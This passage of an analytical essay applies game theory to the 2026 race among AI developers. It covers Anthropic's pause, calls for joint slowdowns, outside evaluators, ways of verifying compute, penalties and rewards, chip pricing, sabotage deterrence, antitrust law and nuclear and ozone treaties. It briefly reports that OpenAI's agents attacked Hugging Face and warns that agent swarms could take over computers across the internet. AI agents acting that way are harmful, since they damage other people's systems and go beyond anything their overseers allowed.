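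Google did not slow down in the same period. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei's plan, it released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. These releases fit the view that restraint only helps competitors, but they also fit Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, in which a follower races until it catches up with a leader that is holding back. Google's behaviour once it catches up would therefore be more informative than its behaviour while it is behind.

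### Calls to slow down together

In July 2026 an open letter called Pacing the Frontier asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI. Fudenberg and Koh report that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed it.

In September, Amodei called for an actual slowdown. He wrote that calls for a pause had made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of the same kind could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the danger. His company has taken six weeks on its own.

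The other company heads gave him varying degrees of support:

- Sam Altman agreed that the industry should pace the frontier, and promised that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators.
- Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.
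- Demis Hassabis also expressed support.
- Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and mentioned that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

Musk's version could make matters worse, because companies that keep developing at full speed but release less lengthen the lag that makes pacing harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Zuckerberg, in effect, describes the game as harmony, because each company already has enough reason of its own to be careful. The delays at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic are evidence for that, but so many break-ins in one summer suggest those reasons had not been strong enough.

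Like the governments' statements, a company's agreement with Amodei revealed little about what it would do. Giving outside evaluators access is a better test because it exposes a company's secrets and mistakes. By mid-October, six METR employees had Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. Anthropic can remove narrowly defined kinds of information, but METR may publicly object to a removal. METR can't access customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models.

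According to the same report, Anthropic and OpenAI had been reluctant and had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. Both companies also choose their own evaluators. Anthropic's other evaluators have much less freedom than METR. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, for example, needs permission to publish. Anthropic had largely kept its promise by early December. OpenAI had made the same promise, but there is less evidence of how far it had kept it.

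Six companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in late September. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI agreed to independent evaluations. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls and auditing, but does not limit how fast a company may develop AI. It could still help, since companies that want to coordinate their pace must first be able to check on each other.

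In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomed the accord but called for legislation. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he did so because he thinks a single company's retreat from its voluntary promises would be enough to endanger the public, an argument that treats AI risk as a weakest-link problem.

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. Their proposal would limit how capable AI gets, whereas Amodei wants to limit how fast it advances. Two companies that both prefer joint restraint can still fail to achieve it because they want different kinds.

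### Who would gain from a joint slowdown

Critics of joint pacing suspect that the leading companies want to protect their position. Fudenberg and Koh cite writers who warn that government intervention could mainly benefit established firms. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that if only companies with large legal teams could meet the rules, those companies would end up writing them and shutting everyone else out. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and objected to letting the industry police itself.

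Amodei gave the critics some support when he wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But the effect on competition depends on the kind of rule. Suppose a leader has a capability of 100 and a follower 90:

- If both may advance by no more than 5 points a year, the gap stays at 10, and the rule protects the leader.
- If nobody may go above 100 until safety work catches up, the follower can draw level, and the rule helps the follower.
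- If every developer must pay for the same audits, the rule favours whichever company has more revenue to pay for them.

The mandatory audits and resident evaluators that Amodei proposes would burden small companies more than large ones, unless the law exempted them. A waiting period modelled on Anthropic's own would apply only to models that advance the frontier, so it would slow the leader most. His plan would therefore not protect Anthropic in every respect, but an established company has an obvious interest in how legislators write the details, which is a good reason not to leave the drafting to the companies.

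Other critics think the plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. If the danger is as great as they believe, slowing the race would only postpone it.

### Other reasons to hurry

A company that says it races because of its rivals may have other reasons, and would then keep racing even if the rivals stopped.

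Money is the most obvious pressure on AI companies to move fast. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, and according to Karpf it had described a potential market worth $30 trillion. Quartz noted that Amodei called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap". Investors who have paid for rapid growth would be unhappy with a slow company even if all its competitors were slow too. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, mentions the theory that the September essay was marketing for the share sale, though he takes Amodei at his word. A company can be sincere about the danger and also know that a reputation for caution attracts customers.

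Belief in the benefits of AI is another reason to move fast. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. To someone who believes this, every year of delay does harm, with or without competitors. If faster progress adds a benefit d for each side in the RAND model, the game becomes a deadlock whenever d is greater than c, the danger that racing adds, because both sides are then better off if both race than if both hold back.

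Anthropic's whole strategy depends on the belief that it is the safest company, which is the saviour premium in Tan's model. Amodei calls the strategy a "race to the top", in which a careful company shows that good practices are possible and rivals copy them. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which safety practice brought them to Anthropic, and says that those companies then become much more interested in that practice. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy within months of its first version, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted such frameworks.

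Amodei admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi calls it a bad trade, because Anthropic draws others into a race to superintelligence in exchange for safety standards that he thinks are still far too low. The copied frameworks are evidence of a race to the top, but publishing a framework requires little sacrifice. The most demanding part of Anthropic's own framework was the promise to pause, which the company found too burdensome to keep alone.

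These motives are hard to separate, because most decisions fit all of them. A company that releases a model early might fear a rival, want the revenue, hope to help patients or think that a less careful company would otherwise release one first. Its executives may not know which reason matters most. The pauses of 2026 are also not independent cases, since they came from two companies within a few months and several followed the same kind of accident.

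The best test would be how a company acts when it knows its rivals have slowed down. A company driven only by fear of them would slow down too, while one driven by profit or by the benefits of AI might not. Anthropic's delay gives its rivals less to fear from it for at least six weeks. But OpenAI and Google still have each other to fear, so even if both continue at full speed until January, either could say the other left it no choice.

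## Changing the incentives to race

OpenAI and Google can each blame the other only while racing remains the best reply to a rival that races. Governments, companies and researchers have proposed many ways to change that. Each of them alters either a payoff or a belief about the rival:

| Measure | What it changes | Game before | Game after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confidence that the rival is holding back | Stag hunt with too little trust | Stag hunt with enough trust |
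| Verification with a prompt response | T falls, because cheating brings less | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
| Penalties, including liability and sabotage | T and P fall | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt, or harmony if they are large |
| Permission for companies to cooperate | R rises, because an agreement carries less legal risk | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
| Sharing technology with a rival that holds back | R and S rise for that rival | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt or harmony |
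| The price of computing power | What a developer can afford to spend on speed and safety | A race in which developers choose how careful to be | A more or a less careful race |

In the RAND illustration, the payoffs T, R, P and S are 77, 70, 65 and 53 when racing adds little danger (c = 5), which is a prisoner's dilemma. When racing adds more danger (c = 20), they are 62, 70, 50 and 38, which is a stag hunt.

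### Checking what a rival is doing

Inspections help most in a stag hunt. With c at 20, a government should hold back if it is more than 60% sure that its rival will. Suppose it is 50% sure, and inspectors would catch a racing rival half the time and never accuse an innocent one. If they find nothing, its confidence rises to 67%, which is enough for it to hold back. A government that starts out only 20% sure needs inspectors who would catch a racing rival at least 83% of the time.

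In a prisoner's dilemma, inspections help only if they let the other country respond. When c is 5, a country that races in secret gets 77 if its rival doesn't find out in time, and 65 if the rival does and races too. Restraint gets it 70, so cheating is worse on average only if the rival has a more than 58% chance of finding out in time. Abraham and colleagues point out more generally that threats of punishment work only between countries that can detect each other's cheating.

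Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, examined how states could oversee work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. Inspectors would have to confirm that declared data centres are doing what their owners claim, and that there are no undeclared ones. This RAND working paper describes six largely independent methods:

| Method | How it would work | Main weakness |
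|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record traces of what they compute | A supplier could build in a back door, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Taps on the cables between chips | Inspectors compare the traffic with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors rerun some of the declared work and check that it accounts for the total computing used | Inspectors probably need trusted computers of their own |
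| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent answers reveal violations | People may lie successfully |
| Intelligence services | States spy on each other | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The methods that rely on people could start soonest. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the chip and device methods until researchers solve a long list of technical problems.

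The hardest part is finding data centres that nobody has declared. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think inspectors with constant physical access could control known sites, if necessary by cutting the power. New chips are fairly easy to track, because TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the memory they need, and ASML alone makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. But millions of chips are already in use. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. It has located the data centres that house only 15% of the 20.2 million, although it looked only for large sites.

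Satellites can reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but they may miss smaller ones. By a rough calculation, a site of that size would need about two months to do as much computation as GPT-4's training required. Today's frontier models are trained with far more, but better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given capability. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden sites to become unworkable before the other checks do.

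Researchers disagree about how ready verification is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that checking compliance with many agreements is probably feasible even at short notice, given enough political will and some help from the countries under inspection. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), treaty proposals depend on tools that don't yet exist in a reliable enough form, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof of what a developer trained. Both can be right, because governments could put inspectors in large data centres soon but can't yet check the centres remotely while keeping the owners' secrets safe.

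Limits on research itself would be even harder to check, because a few people with a modest number of chips can develop a better algorithm. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) looks for ways to check such limits, and acknowledges that this work could also help people evade them. Evaluators inside a company, like METR's at Anthropic, can see what researchers are working on, which a power meter can't show, but they can't rule out a secret project elsewhere.

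### Why a pause gets harder to police

Even good verification may not support a long pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. In this model, the pause can last only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs less than each country gains from cooperating.

At the start, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch the halted leader. This is longer than its six-month lag because it learns much of what it knows from the leader's advances, and has less to learn as it catches up. But in the model, computing power doubles every six months even during the pause, so a cheat can progress faster later on. After two years the follower could catch up in less than six months. The leader then has less time to notice and respond, so deterrence requires more monitoring:

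| Terms of the agreement | How long cooperation can last |
|---|---|
| Basic example | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't begin |

Gan set out to test proposals such as Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for the United States and China to pause for five years from 2035. None of the agreements in the table lasts nearly that long. The dates depend on assumed payoffs and don't predict when a real agreement would fail, but the mechanism is plausible. In the model, the problem comes from the growth of computing power, which suggests a remedy. If the two countries stopped adding chips during a pause, they would keep the response time they started with, at least until better algorithms shortened it.

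### Promises that depend on the rival

A government that doesn't want to hold back alone can promise to hold back if its rival does. In a stag hunt, one country can even hold back first. With c at 20, if it does so visibly, its rival gets 70 by holding back too and 62 by racing, so a rival that understands its interests will follow. The promise fails if the rival sees less danger in racing, or if one side can't see what the other is doing.

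In a prisoner's dilemma the same promise is worthless without enforcement, because the rival would race anyway. Now suppose that c is 5 and that a court or another authority imposes a penalty on any country that races:

| Penalty for racing | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77 | 70 | 65 | 53 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 10 | 67 | 70 | 55 | 53 | Stag hunt, with 40% trust required |
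| 15 | 62 | 70 | 50 | 53 | Harmony |

Conditional promises not to race can work only if the penalty for racing exceeds T − R, which is 7, and they become unnecessary only if it exceeds P − S, which is 12. National governments can impose such penalties on companies, but penalties on states depend on how other states react.

Dividing restraint into small steps can partly replace an outside authority. If the two countries spread the same restraint over ten stages, a country that cheats gains only 0.7 in the stage when it cheats. If its rival then stops cooperating, the cheat loses 0.5 in each later stage, so the prospect of two more stages is enough to deter cheating. As with the bakeries on the condemned street, this works only if neither side knows which stage will be the last.

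A conditional promise also requires agreement about when the condition has been met. If two developers both made Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors, each could wait indefinitely for the other to show that it is being careful.

### Punishment and reward between developers

Developers can also put pressure on each other directly. In *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts suggested that developers could refuse to share knowledge with careless rivals or damage their reputations, so that those rivals struggle to recruit. Careful developers could get help instead.

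*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds such incentives to the imitation model in which unsafe teams work 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. In that model, safe development is better for all the developers when the risk of disaster is above 33%, but it spreads by imitation only when the risk is above 78%.

A punisher in the new model works safely and slows down any rival that doesn't, but this slows the punisher down too. If the punishment brings both teams to a standstill, safe development can displace unsafe development at any risk between 33% and 78%. At a risk of 50%, for example, an unsafe team earns 75 a round against a safe team that doesn't punish it, and nothing against one that does. Two safe teams earn 50 each, so punishment turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

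Punishing unsafe teams works even though the punisher loses as much speed as the offender. But when every team is safe, punishers do no better than safe teams that never punish, so the punishers can gradually disappear, and unsafe teams can then return.

Punishment can also slow useful work. Below 33%, the developers do better if they all take risks. In that range, punishment that slows the target a lot but hardly slows the punisher makes them too cautious.

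Rewards don't have this drawback. A rewarder gives up some of its own speed to help other safe teams go faster, and it has the edge over unsafe teams when the risk is above

1 − (1 + speed given − speed lost) / (3 × speed of an unsafe team).

If it gives 3 and loses 1.5, the threshold falls from 78% to 44%. Safe teams that accept help without giving any do better still, so teams that give help stay rare, though they help safe development spread. Between 33% and 78%, punishment usually works better unless the rewards are large and the giver loses little. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when nobody knows how risky a technology is, and punishment when the risk is clearly high. But in the real race, helping careful companies go faster could bring dangerous capabilities sooner, so sharing safety methods would be a better reward than sharing capability research.

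Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, tried to avoid the harm from punishment without having to know the risk. In their model, two developers can pledge to each other to work safely, and only a developer that breaks its pledge faces punishment. Developers that pledge and punish violations work safely when the other developer has also pledged, but cut safety when it hasn't, so a rival can't exploit them by refusing to pledge.

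When the risk is low, developers that openly refuse to pledge come to dominate, which is best for developers as a group. At intermediate risks, developers that pledge and punish offenders dominate instead. The results are similar if an outside institution punishes offenders. But if punishment harms the punisher as much as the offender, some developers pledge and then cheat.

The scheme depends on teams noticing every breach by the next round. It also exempts careless developers that never pledged, which is reasonable in a model where a disaster ruins only the developer that took the risk. If a disaster would hurt everyone, as with losing control of a superintelligence, that exemption could defeat the scheme.

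### The price of computing power

A government can also influence developers by changing what they pay for computing power, for example by taxing chips or subsidising cloud services. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) found that more expensive computing can make the race more dangerous, although it might seem that it would slow the race and make it safer.

Each developer in their model buys computing power and divides it between performance, which raises its chance of winning, and safety. When developers are identical, a higher price increases safety only if

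θ > α/β,

where α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with computing power, and θ measures how much harder a more capable system is to make safe. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, a developer has an 80% chance of avoiding a disaster, and a price rise makes it halve its spending on both safety and performance. If θ is 2, its chance of avoiding disaster rises to about 85%, because the weaker system is so much easier to control. If θ is 0.5, the chance falls to about 77%, because the lost safety work matters more.

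A very large subsidy to one developer makes the race safe, because its rivals can't compete and it can be careful without falling behind, but a smaller one can make the race more dangerous. Helping a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its competitors often reduces safety. In many cases it is better to help the developer that is less worried about a disaster, because that developer is more likely to cut safety under pressure, so relieving that pressure does more good.

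This is a reason to doubt that a government can make the race safer just by giving its favourite company cheap chips. The same may be true of export controls, which could make a rival cut corners if they leave it somewhat behind but still in the race. Jensen and colleagues tested their claims on many sets of numbers but didn't prove them. Their result for very large subsidies also assumes that a developer values performance only because it helps to win, whereas real companies earn more from better systems even without a rival.

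### The threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states can deter each other from seizing control of superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close. A state could start with spying and covert interference in training, then escalate to overt cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war.

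Sabotage works like the penalties above, except that it is uncertain. In the RAND prisoner's dilemma, if sabotage would lower a racing country's payoff by 20, a 35% chance of it cancels the gain from racing while the rival holds back. A chance above 60% makes restraint better even when the rival races, so the threat could work without a treaty or trust.

The first difficulty is detection, because a state can't sabotage a project it doesn't know about. A developer that fears sabotage has a strong incentive to hide its work or spread it over many small sites. An attack on a data centre also leaves intact the researchers' knowledge and any copies of the model stored elsewhere.

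The thresholds for attack are also unclear. Everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but AI capabilities grow gradually, and ordinary commercial training might look like a bid for dominance. A state will attack harmless projects if it sets its threshold too low, and may act too late if it sets it too high. Unless both sides know where the threshold is, a developer can cross it by accident.

Finally, an attack could escalate. A government might retaliate against power stations or military targets, possibly after mistaking an accident for sabotage. The risk of retaliation also makes the threat of sabotage less believable, because a government may rather accept a rival's progress than start a war. The threat could even speed up the race, since a developer that expects an attack has a reason to finish in secret before it comes. The threat is probably most useful as a reason to accept inspections,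 which would make both surprise breakthroughs and mistaken attacks less likely.

### Whether companies may agree to slow down

Competition law works in the opposite direction, because it penalizes joint restraint. Suppose two companies have the payoffs of the RAND stag hunt, and each expects that agreeing to slow down would cost it 9 in fines and lawsuits. The payoff from mutual restraint, R, falls from 70 to 61, just below the 62 from racing alone, and the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

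In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. When rivals agree to limit output, courts usually condemn the agreement without considering its benefits. Safety isn't a reliable defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous work. An agreement between AI developers to delay new models would run into the same objection.

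Even a public conditional promise can create antitrust risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Valassis, which printed advertising inserts, after its chief executive told investors that the company would raise prices if its only rival did. The commission treated this as an invitation to collude. An AI company that publicly offers to slow down if its competitors do has a better moral justification, but its offer takes a similar form.

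Some kinds of cooperation between companies carry less antitrust risk. Courts generally weigh the benefits of joint research and technical standards against any harm to competition, and American law limits the damages for joint research ventures that notify the authorities. Shared tests for dangerous capabilities would therefore be much easier to defend than an agreed limit on the pace of development. Any company may also slow down on its own, as Sacks said when Amodei and other executives asked for an exemption.

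An official's reassurance wouldn't protect an agreement from private plaintiffs, who can sue for three times their losses. The Defense Production Act already offers stronger protection. It lets the president approve voluntary agreements for national defence and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. Whether an AI slowdown would qualify is uncertain. Congress could also exempt such an agreement from antitrust law, or impose the same limit on everyone so the companies wouldn't need an agreement.

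The EU's main antitrust rule, Article 101 of its founding treaty, bans anticompetitive agreements, including those that limit "technical development". It exempts agreements that bring enough benefits, provided consumers get a fair share, the restrictions go no further than necessary and some competition remains. In 1999 the European Commission allowed washing machine makers to agree to stop selling their least efficient models, partly because of the environmental benefits. But in 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required.

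An agreement to meet a higher safety standard looks more like the washing machine case. A general slowdown would be harder to justify, because the companies would have to show that a narrower agreement couldn't prevent the same harm. Under either system, companies could abuse an exemption that also let them discuss prices or divide up customers.

### Two treaties that changed the payoffs

In the early 1960s, President Kennedy warned that many more countries might soon have nuclear weapons. About 40 countries can now make them, but only nine have them. In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft, Stafford and Trager (2022) attribute part of this success to the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build them, and received help with civilian nuclear technology in return.

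In Stafford and Trager's model, sharing technology can keep a rival out of a race when paying it can't. A leader that pays over time has no reason to continue once it is far enough ahead. If it pays everything at the start, the rival can take the money and race anyway. Sharing technology keeps the rival close enough to start racing again if the leader breaks the agreement. The bargain doesn't require perfect monitoring, but when winning is worth a lot, it works only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large.

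The treaty had other support, including American promises to defend allies that might otherwise have wanted their own bombs. One weakness that matters for AI was that inspectors originally concentrated on declared sites. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had been running a large secret programme. Inspectors later gained broader powers, but North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. A similar bargain for AI would also be harder to design, because a model that helps with medical research may help with weapons research too.

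The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, addressed a problem more like a commons. For the United States, the game was close to harmony. A government study estimated that if the country cut these chemicals on its own, the long-run benefits would be about $1.4 trillion, mainly from preventing skin cancer, and the cost about $21 billion. Many other countries had less to gain, so the treaty changed their payoffs by restricting members' trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out and by giving poorer members money and more time to comply.

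The trade restrictions hurt non-members more as more countries joined. Suppose a country saves 5 by staying out but loses 1 in trade for every ten members. It stays out while there are fewer than 50 members and joins once there are more. The restrictions thus turned what might have been a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt with a tipping point, and eventually every country in the United Nations joined. Gan cites the economist Scott Barrett's argument that environmental treaties succeed when their terms make joining and complying worthwhile for each country.

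Cheating was also hard to hide, because the chemicals could be detected in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell soon afterwards. A secret training run could not be detected by sampling the air. Industry also developed substitutes for most uses of the chemicals, but a country that wants the most capable AI may not accept a less capable substitute.

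The closest equivalent to the protocol's trade restrictions would be a rule that members sell advanced chips and chipmaking machines only to one another. This is practical because there are few suppliers. But the United States already withholds its best chips from China, so it would have to offer them as a reward for joining. Those chips would help China race if it later broke the agreement. The offer will also be worth less as China's own chips improve.
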